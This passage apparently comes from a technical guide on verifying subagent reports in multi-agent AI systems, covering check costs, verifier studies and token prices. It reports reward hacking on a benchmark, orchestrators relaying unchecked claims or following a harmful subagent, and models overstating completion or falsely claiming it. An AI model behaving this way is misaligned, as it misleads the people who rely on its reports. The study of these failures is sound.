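Suppose the team estimates a 20% chance that C missed a call, an 80% chance that a second search would find it, and a $2,000 loss to the shop if the renewal script breaks. The second search prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $320. If it costs $2, it would be worth running even if each of the three estimates were four times too high. Now suppose B also reports correcting a spelling mistake in a comment. If the chance of error is 2%, the chance of detecting it is 90% and the loss is $1, a check saves less than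 two cents on average, which may be less than the price of a model call.

The formula leaves out false alarms. When a verifier rejects a true claim, the orchestrator has correct work redone, so *c* should include the expected cost of that rework.

The value of *p* should fall when a claim passes a check, by an amount that depends on what share of false claims the check catches. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false. If matching quotations catches 10% of the false claims, it removes 2 and leaves 18 among 98, so a claim that passes still has about an 18% chance of being false. The orchestrator therefore has little reason to relax just because every quotation matched. A check that catches 80% of the false claims leaves 4 among 84, or about 5%.

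When there are too many claims to check, the orchestrator can check some at random. If a share *f* of the claims is false, one random check finds a false claim with probability *fd* and finds none with probability 1 − *fd*. The chance that *k* checks catch at least one is then about

1 − (1 − fd)^k.

If 10% of claims are false and a check catches 90% of the false claims it examines, checking ten randomly chosen claims has a 61% chance (1 − 0.91^10) of catching at least one false claim. Reaching 95% takes 32 checks.

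The 61% is an average that applies when errors are unrelated, but in practice they tend to cluster. Among the reports Yang and colleagues studied, more than a third of those with an unfaithful claim had at least three such claims. If some reports have many errors and others have none, checking a sample of claims from one report finds an error less often, on average, than the formula suggests. Clustering also means that a false claim in the sample is a good reason to check the rest of that report more closely.

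### Which claims to check first

Random checks are a poor way to verify one particular claim. If C's report contains 50 claims and the orchestrator checks ten at random, the claim that the list of calls is complete has a 20% chance of being checked. If a check catches 90% of errors, the orchestrator has only an 18% chance of catching an error in that claim.

B will rely on that claim and edit only the files on C's list. If the list is incomplete, B's edits, B's tests and the final message to the team may all miss the same files. The loss *L* includes all of this work, and it grows with every step the orchestrator takes before it notices the error. Yang and colleagues found that errors that users caught were followed by a median of 19 further tool calls.

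Before sending its next instruction, the orchestrator should check the claims that would change that instruction if they were false. It can then check a random sample of the remaining claims to estimate how reliable the report is overall and to catch any important claim it had wrongly considered minor.

### When subagents agree

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows when it is a mistake to check the cases in which subagents give different answers to the same question. It uses a mathematical model in which nine workers each vote yes or no and the majority decides.

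In ordinary cases, 90% of the total, each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the other 10%, the workers share a failure, such as a misleading source, and most of them are wrong. A verifier, which is wrong 2% of the time, can replace the majority's answer with its own. Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated the error for three ways of choosing which cases to send to the verifier, with the same number of checks for each. "Close votes" are those decided by 5 to 4 or 6 to 3.

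| Workers wrong during a shared failure | Cases checked | Error with no checks | Error when checking close votes | Error when checking at random | Error when checking in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

When a shared failure misleads each worker 80% of the time, the best policy is to check close votes. At 90%, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, and the best policy is to check unanimous votes first.

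A severe shared failure often produces a unanimous wrong answer. The probability that a case is ordinary and all nine workers are right is 0.9 × 0.8^9, or about 0.121. The probability that a shared failure occurs and makes all nine wrong is 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 0.039. Nearly all unanimous votes arise in one of these ways, so a unanimous vote is wrong about 0.039 / (0.121 + 0.039), or 24%, of the time. With the milder failure, it is wrong only 10% of the time.

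The verifier also must not share the subagents' failure. If it is always wrong in the cases where they fail together, checking every vote in the milder version gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. An orchestrator may therefore gain nothing from sending a verifier to the same outdated tutorial that misled its subagents.

The study used no language models. Krishnamaneni and Kurni assume that every check uses the same amount of resources and that workers' errors are independent apart from the shared failure. Finding the best order also requires knowing the error rates, which a team would have to estimate from cases with known answers. Their model includes only votes, but an orchestrator can also check whether the answers share an origin.

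### Checking the result instead of the account

A verifier that reads only a report or transcript depends on what the agent chose to do and record. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built one that works on the delivered files as well. It takes a finished run and returns a certificate, which lists the claims, the conditions each has to meet, the evidence for each condition and a verdict. For B's upgrade, it would work roughly like this:

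1. One model divides B's run into claims and records which depend on which. It does this before any check, so the results cannot influence what it lists.
2. Another model works out what a successful upgrade requires. It sees the task and basic information about the original files, but not B's report or changes. B therefore cannot shrink the goal to "the 180 tests pass".
3. A critic looks for a situation in which every condition holds but the upgrade has failed, such as a broken refund. It also looks for conditions that would reject a correct upgrade. If it finds either, the conditions have to be revised.
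4. For each condition, one model proposes a way to check it, a second carries out the check, and a third reviews whether the check was adequate and done properly.
5. A conventional program combines the results into a verdict. No model can award a pass.

The program returns "verified" only if every required condition holds and the evidence is conclusive. If the evidence is weaker, it returns "supported", and if some conditions couldn't be checked, it returns "partial". A check that crashes counts as no evidence and leaves the result "unverified". A result that rests entirely on the agent's recorded tool calls is also "unverified". The program returns "refuted" only if there is a conclusive counterexample.

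Sun and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They had the verifier choose the best of five existing runs for each of 89 tasks. They had only transcripts of the runs, so they repeated the recorded commands to recreate the final files. The choice mattered for 36 tasks, because all five runs had passed the benchmark's tests on 50 tasks and none had passed on the other three.

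For comparison, they used LLM-as-a-Verifier, a method in which a model reads the transcripts and gives each run a score.

| Method | Correct choices, all 89 tasks | Correct choices, 36 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| Scores from DeepSeek V4 Flash, as published | about 78 | about 28 |
| Certificates from GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |

With the same model, certificates led to six more correct choices than scores did. The scores were hard to use because 77% of them lay between 0.45 and 0.55. But certificates beat the best published scores by only about two tasks. The counting rule may also favor certificates, because a choice counts as correct if any run tied for the top rank passes, and ties are more likely with five verdicts than with decimal scores.

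The six wrong choices have three causes. In two tasks, the verifier passed a failing run because its checks relied on files that the agent had left behind. In another two, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only run that had passed. In the last two, it could not carry out the decisive checks, so it could not verify any of the runs. One of these checks needed an image model that the verifier's protected environment could not run.

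In a second experiment, an agent could submit claims and receive any counterexamples while it was still working. FrontierMath consists of hard mathematics problems, and CyberGym tasks require inputs that crash software with a known fault.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
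| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 6 | 16 |
| CyberGym, selected tasks | 50 | 37 | 45 | 3 | 11 |

Each agent attempted each task once, so chance may explain part of the difference. The verifier also made the runs about ten times as long. The agent without the verifier might have solved more tasks if it had also had the extra time or the chance to correct a rejected answer.

The verifier sometimes found errors that the benchmark had missed. One task asked for fast code to find a small matrix's largest eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector. An agent used a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices that fails through rounding when the entries differ enormously in size. The code got full marks because the benchmark's correctness tests used only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and returned one for which the code gives a wrong eigenvector. Sun and colleagues call the solution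 reward hacking, meaning that it exploits a weakness in the scoring. It may instead have been an ordinary numerical mistake, although the agent kept the shortcut after its own stress test had shown this kind of failure.

An orchestrator needs this kind of evidence from a verifier, because it can run the code on that one matrix without repeating the search. The study doesn't show how far an orchestrator could trust a "verified" verdict on a single report, because the main test was only to pick the best of five runs. The study also used only one verifier model and didn't remove individual steps to see which ones helped.

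### Checking every claim before anyone builds on it

When claims depend on one another, it may be hard to predict which will matter. Danus, a system of agents for research-level mathematics (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), checks all of them, so it doesn't have to predict this. An orchestrator plans the work, and three to nine subagents search for proofs in parallel. Each subagent submits one statement at a time, with its proof and a list of the earlier results the proof uses.

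A verifier then checks the proof. The system starts a new copy for every submission, so the verifier has no record of the author or earlier attempts, but it can open the results that the proof cites. If the proof passes, the statement enters a shared graph of facts that all subagents may use. If not, the subagent receives the verifier's objections and can revise. The orchestrator does none of the detailed mathematics, so it cannot add an unchecked statement to the graph.

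Most of the checked facts are not used in the final proof. A theorem about geometric structures called foliations used 77 of the 784 facts in its graph, and a theorem about matroids, which generalize linear independence, used 664 of 3,157. By the cost formula, checking the unused facts was worthwhile only if nobody could have known beforehand which facts the proof would use. In the payment upgrade, the orchestrator knows that B will act on C's list, so checking everything would be harder to justify.

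The graph also limits the damage from errors. If someone finds a false fact, Danus removes it along with every fact that depends on it. In one project, human experts noticed that a reference used a faulty definition of "nilpotent". Danus withdrew 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof. If reports listed which claims depend on which, an orchestrator could do the same and find every edit by B that relied on a mistake by C.

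Liu and colleagues report that the verifier "produced essentially no false positives" on their problems, meaning that it almost never accepted a bad proof. The exceptions skipped a few steps or relied on a wrong reference, which the verifier missed because it assumes that cited references are correct. This is the researchers' summary of their own projects, in which human experts checked the finished papers, not an error rate from a test with known false proofs. Mistakes in the many facts that no paper used could have gone unnoticed.

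Rethlas, an earlier system, has the same kind of subagent and the same verifier as Danus but follows one line of reasoning at a time. It failed three times on the matroid problem, which Danus solved. The comparison supports working in parallel with shared facts, but it does not show how much the verifier contributed, because both systems had it.

Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case because a proof contains most of what a reader needs to check it. Checking a claim such as "no other file calls charge()" requires reading files that the reader has not seen.

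Danus checks its final text separately, because joining true facts into an argument can introduce errors. In a project on singularities, the first draft misstated an important lemma although the facts behind it were sound. The verifier rejected the draft, and Danus corrected it. An orchestrator that combines three good reports into one message can make the same kind of mistake, so the message needs its own check.

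The agent that writes Danus's progress reports works under similar restrictions. It sees only the problem and the verified mathematics, may not give a numerical estimate of progress, and may call a result proven only if a fact settles it with no conditions left open. Liu and colleagues introduced these rules because without them a model would describe an argument with an unproven condition as "essentially complete".

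### Whether orchestrators use the evidence they receive

All of this assumes that an orchestrator checks reports when it can. Little has been published on how often it does, and the existing evidence is not encouraging.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". This statement came from a review before publication, in which Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves as an orchestrator, and cited internal reports and preliminary measurements of this problem.

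Anthropic published the review, called it "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to analyze systems with several agents in the future. The statement shows that people at Anthropic had noticed the behavior, but it includes no figures on how common the behavior is.

Other results in the card show that Opus 5 can find flaws in material it did not produce. When Anthropic gave it datasets with planted errors, or code that handled the data badly, the model reported the problem every time. But in that test the model worked with the data directly, whereas an orchestrator sees a subagent's summary and must first decide whether to open the data.

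Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, invents inputs and falsely claims completion less often than earlier models. These improvements don't necessarily mean that the model checks its subagents more often. If C reports 14 calls and the orchestrator tells the team that there are 14, the orchestrator has described its input correctly, even if it never checked the count.

Some orchestrators also disregard evidence that they already have. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. When another subagent's evidence contradicted the harmful subagent's response, the orchestrators still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness. A language model scored the runs, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96.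 The rate may not apply when a subagent makes an honest mistake rather than pursuing a harmful goal.

Mao and colleagues also tried having orchestrators verify before acting. This helped only when the harness passed on enough evidence from the subagents, so telling an orchestrator to verify is of limited use if the reports contain nothing it can check.

A team can make important checks independent of the orchestrator's judgment, as Danus does by letting only verified statements into its graph. In the payment upgrade, the harness could block B from starting until a second search was on record and code had compared the two lists of calls. If the lists differed, B would have to wait until someone explained the difference. The team would have to write this rule before the work began, so it would need to recognize by then that the upgrade depends on C's list.

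## What evidence costs in tokens and context

If C attaches the file path and text of every call to charge(), the team pays for this evidence in four ways:

- C has to write the extra text, and may have to run another command to get it.
- The orchestrator has to read it.
- The harness sends it to the model again on every later turn. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request, and each round of tool calls leads to another request.
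- Someone has to check it, for example by opening the files.

A token does not cost the same in each case. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* names three things that matter: which model runs, whether it reads or writes the token, and whether the token comes from a cache. A cache holds text that the provider has already processed, so a later request that begins with the same text costs less. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these prices for Claude Opus 5.5:

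| What happens to the text | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| The model writes it | $20 |
| The model reads it for the first time | $4, or $5 with storage in a five-minute cache |
| The model reads it again from the cache | $0.20 |

On Anthropic's other models, a cached token costs 2.5% to 10% of the normal input price. The discount matters because agents process so many of the same tokens again on later turns. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of programming tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, most of them presumably repeated from earlier turns.

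The cache also expires. In Claude Code it lasts an hour for most subscribers, but five minutes by default for users who pay by the token. If an orchestrator with 50,000 tokens in its context waits ten minutes for B's tests, sending that text in its next request costs $0.25 instead of $0.01. A one-hour cache would prevent this, but storing text in it costs twice the normal input price.

### What delegation costs without any evidence

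In June 2025, Anthropic reported that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. These figures suggest that a multi-agent system used nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent.

Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from giving several agents the same background, sending messages between them and summarizing results for the next agent. Anthropic also reports that agent teams in Claude Code, whose members each run as a separate instance, use about 7 times as many tokens as a standard session when the members plan their work before starting. Anthropic has not published the data behind these figures.

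UT Austin's 2026 course slides, *Parallel subagents*, still use the figure of 15. They also describe a project in which sixteen Claude agents wrote a compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, about 14 read for each one written.

Using more tokens can improve results. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. How agents use them also matters. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. Every design used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and attempted the same 3,302 tasks three times.

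| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Tokens relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which searches for better instructions for its agents, was more accurate than the single agent. ChatEval used over four times the tokens and did slightly worse, perhaps partly because its agents sometimes discarded correct answers. On 371 math problems where the researchers could compare the first agent's answer with the final one, 36 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right.

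The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and assigns it to other agents, answered 46.67% correctly and used 28% fewer tokens than the single agent, which answered 37.58% correctly. But each design attempted GAIA only once, and all six designs were less accurate than the single agent when Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B. The single agent could also hand web research to a search helper, so it wasn't working entirely alone on these tasks.

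Claude Code did much better on GAIA than any of these designs. It ran on GPT-4.1 with separate agents for planning, solving, verifying and writing, and answered 66.67% correctly with about 53,000 tokens per task, roughly a ninth of what the single agent used. Its agents saved evidence to files and checked each other's answers. But Claude Code also differed in its tools, time limits and the way it grouped tasks, so the result doesn't show that the evidence or the checks helped.

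None of these studies isolates how requiring evidence affects token use or errors. An experiment could do so by having the same subagents do the same tasks with and without evidence in their reports, and counting the tokens used and the errors the orchestrator passes on. Without such an experiment, a team can calculate how many tokens the evidence adds but can only guess how many errors it prevents.

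### Three ways to report 96 claims

Suppose eight subagents each return 12 claims, and each claim takes 40 tokens to state. The team could ask for three kinds of report:

- Bare claims take 96 × 40 = 3,840 tokens.
- Claims with an excerpt, an address and a label take 140 tokens each, or 13,440 in all.
- Claims with a 15-token pointer take 55 tokens each, or 5,280 in all. If the orchestrator opens a tenth of the sources and reads 1,000 tokens each time, this adds about 9,600 tokens, for a total of 14,880.

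Pointers put slightly more text into the orchestrator's context than excerpts do, although the reports with pointers are less than half as long.

At the prices for Opus 5.5, with a five-minute cache that never expires between turns and 50 further turns after the reports arrive, the three designs cost:

| Design | Writing the reports | First reading | 50 later turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
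| Bare claims | 7.7¢ | 1.9¢ | 3.8¢ | 13¢ |
| Excerpt, address and label | 26.9¢ | 6.7¢ | 13.4¢ | 47¢ |
| Pointer, with a tenth opened | 10.6¢ | 7.4¢ | 14.9¢ | 33¢ |

Pointers cost less than excerpts because subagents have to write the excerpts, and output tokens are the most expensive. If code inserts the excerpts, as in Anthropic's citation feature, the subagents do not have to generate them.

All three totals are small compared with the cost of the research. If each of the eight subagents reads 50,000 tokens just once, the reading alone costs $2.00. Excerpts would add 34 cents. That has to be weighed against the repairs that follow a false report, which took a median of 19 tool calls in the cases Yang and colleagues traced.

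The 34-cent figure applies only if the subagents already have the evidence. A only needs to copy the sentence about charge(), which is already in its context when it writes its report. B edited a file after its last test run, so it may have to run the tests again, which takes at least one more request with everything in B's context. Looking for a source after writing the claim costs even more, because the subagent has to find and read the page again.

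Twelve claims with excerpts come to 1,680 tokens, which also fits the length that Anthropic describes for subagents' summaries, often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The eight-field record that A returned for its finding about whole cents probably takes about 200 tokens, so twelve such records would exceed that range at about 2,400.

Some summaries are much shorter. In an example from Anthropic, a subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history for a customer-support agent and passes on 50 to 100. This leaves no room for excerpts, but the summary includes the order number as a pointer, which the support agent can use to look up the order again.

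### When an excerpt is cheaper than a pointer

The comparison depends on how often the orchestrator opens a source and how much it then reads. Let *e* be the number of tokens that the copied evidence adds to a claim, *r* the length of a pointer, *s* the share of sources the orchestrator opens, and *w* the number of tokens it reads each time.

With copied evidence, each claim adds *e* tokens to the orchestrator's context. With a pointer, each claim adds *r* tokens, plus *w* tokens in a share *s* of cases, or *r* + *s* × *w* on average. Copying the evidence is therefore cheaper when

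e < r + s × w.

In the example, *e* is 100 and *r* + *s* × *w* is 15 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 115, so the design with the excerpt uses 15 fewer tokens per claim, or 1,440 fewer over 96 claims.

The two are equal when *s* = (*e* − *r*)/*w*. Anthropic estimates the length of some typical sources, which gives these break-even points:

| What the orchestrator reads on opening | Tokens | Excerpt is cheaper if it would open more than |
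|---|---|---|
| A few lines around the passage | 200 | 42.5% of sources |
| One section | 1,000 | 8.5% |
| Average web page | 2,500 | 3.4% |
| Large documentation page | 25,000 | 0.34% |
| PDF of a research paper | 125,000 | 0.07% |

The lengths in the first two rows are invented. The table shows why a pointer should include a page or line number. If A cites "page 41" and the orchestrator's tool can open a single page, *w* is a few hundred tokens. If the tool can only load whole documents, opening ten research papers would take 1.25 million tokens, more than the one-million-token context window of Anthropic's larger models.

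The rule assumes that an orchestrator with an excerpt never opens the source. In practice it may still want to read the surrounding text. If excerpts only reduce the share of sources it opens from *s* to *t*, they are cheaper when

e − r < (s − t) × w.

With the example's numbers, the excerpts have to prevent at least 8.5 source openings per 100 claims. They would probably prevent more than that if the orchestrator mostly opens sources to find out what they contain, and fewer if it opens them because it doubts the subagent.

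The rule is also based on tokens rather than money. At Opus 5.5's prices and with 50 later turns, the break-even point for a 1,000-token section rises from 8.5% to about 20%, because the subagent has to write the excerpt. An orchestrator that opens 10% of its sources should therefore prefer pointers if it wants to save money, and excerpts if it wants to save room in its context.

### How long input affects accuracy

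Models can become less accurate long before their context window is full, so the space used may matter even though 13,440 tokens take up little more than 1% of a one-million-token window.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer input hurts a model's performance even when the model can find everything it needs (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*). They put the facts of a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

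Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly when the input was 30,000 tokens long, as many as with short input, but its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower. Du and colleagues report drops of 13.9% to 85% across all the tasks and five models. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the filler essays with blank spaces, and when they prevented the model from attending to the filler.

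The larger commercial models gave mixed results. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 percentage points on grade-school math and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 lost 6.0 points on the math and 67.6 on the questions, while Gemini gained 6.2 on the math and lost 3.9 on the questions. These models are now old, and newer ones may handle 30,000 tokens without difficulty. For the two small models in the study, much of the loss came within the first 7,000 tokens, fewer than the 9,600 that excerpts add to 96 claims.

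Du and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model recite the relevant facts and then answer from a new, shorter prompt containing them. This raised GPT-4o's score on RULER, a test of long input, by up to 4%. An excerpt from a subagent may help similarly, because it gives the orchestrator the one sentence it needs without the page around it.

The losses can be larger when an agent has to act. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, cites a study in which web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks placed in a longer history. The information they needed was still in their context windows.

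In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that recent open-weight models increasingly gave up or returned a low-confidence answer as the context grew during long web searches, well before they reached the context limit. This happened more often when the context contained many failed attempts. On BrowseComp, 53.4% of Qwen3.5's runs ended this way, and telling the model to keep searching reduced the share only to 53.0%.

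Xia and colleagues then compared seven ways of keeping the context short, including subagents that return only summaries. With subagents, the share for Qwen3.5 fell to 6.4%, and its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 35.0% to 54.0%. Averaged over three benchmarks, subagents were the best of the seven methods for Qwen3.5 (64.9%, up from 54.4%) but the worst for GLM-4.7 (57.5%, up from 51.8%). Subagents also raised the average number of tool calls on BrowseComp from 22 to 57 for Qwen3.5 and from 28 to 66 for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to this extra searching, which a shorter context makes possible.

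If seeing failed attempts makes a model less likely to keep trying, a subagent should report them in a one-line coverage statement instead of attaching its full search log, though the study did not test evidence in the summaries.

### Checks that stay outside the context

Checking evidence with ordinary code adds almost nothing to the orchestrator's context. If 96 excerpts come from 96 average web pages, a model would have to read 240,000 tokens to check them all against their sources. A program can compare them with saved copies of the pages and return one line, such as "94 match; claims 17 and 63 do not." The model then needs to read only the evidence for those two claims. A program can also verify Ghosh's signed messages, which take 4 to 6 kilobytes for a single claim, without showing them to a model.

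Code can also shorten evidence before the model reads it. Anthropic suggests having Claude Code search a 10,000-line log for "ERROR" and show the model only the matching lines, which cuts tens of thousands of tokens to hundreds. But a filter can hide a problem, as in the Biome case, so the harness should keep the full log and report the exit code and the number of tests along with the filtered lines.

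To check whether a passage supports a claim, the harness can give each claim and its 1,000-token passage to a separate verifier and pass only the rejected claims to the orchestrator. At Anthropic's prices, reading 96 such passages costs about 38 cents with Opus 5.5 and about one cent with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, not counting the instructions and answers. Someone would first have to test whether Haiku judges support well enough. The harness should also send Haiku the passages in separate requests, because Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 requests with prompts over 100,000 tokens.

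### Storing evidence in files

Anthropic advises having subagents save large outputs in files or other external storage and pass "lightweight references" to the orchestrator. This saves tokens, because agents don't have to copy the output through the conversation, and avoids losing information when one agent restates another's work. According to Anthropic, this works particularly well for code, reports and charts.

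Some harnesses automatically move long tool results to files. LangChain's *Context Management for Deep Agents* describes a software kit that does this for any result longer than 20,000 tokens and gives the model the file's path and first ten lines. The preview helps the model decide whether to open the file, but the first ten lines are a poor preview of a test log because many test programs print their failures and totals at the end.

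Anthropic notes that opening files during the work is slower than giving the model prepared data, and that an agent without good guidance can waste its context on the wrong files. Each round of opening files also resends the whole conversation. For an orchestrator with 50,000 tokens in its context, this resending costs about one cent if it opens ten files in one round, and about ten cents if it opens them one at a time.

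If nobody opens the file that a report points to, the orchestrator knows no more than it would from a bare claim. The pointer may even do harm, because a claim with a path next to it looks supported. The file can still help someone who investigates later, if it still exists and no other agent has overwritten it, but it cannot prevent a mistake in the current job.

The orchestrator also has to decide which files to open before it knows what they contain. The team can help by asking for excerpts only where the next step depends on the claim. If 10 of the 96 claims have excerpts and the other 86 have pointers, the reports take 10 × 140 + 86 × 55 = 6,130 tokens. The orchestrator could then open seven of the other sources, at 1,000 tokens each, and use slightly fewer tokens than if every claim had an excerpt.

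For the payment upgrade, C could save its list of calls in a file and return the number of calls, the search command, the commit identifier and the file's path. B could open the file directly, so the orchestrator would never have the list in its context and could not miscopy a line number. But the orchestrator also could not notice that the renewal script was missing from the list, so the harness's comparison with a second search would matter more.
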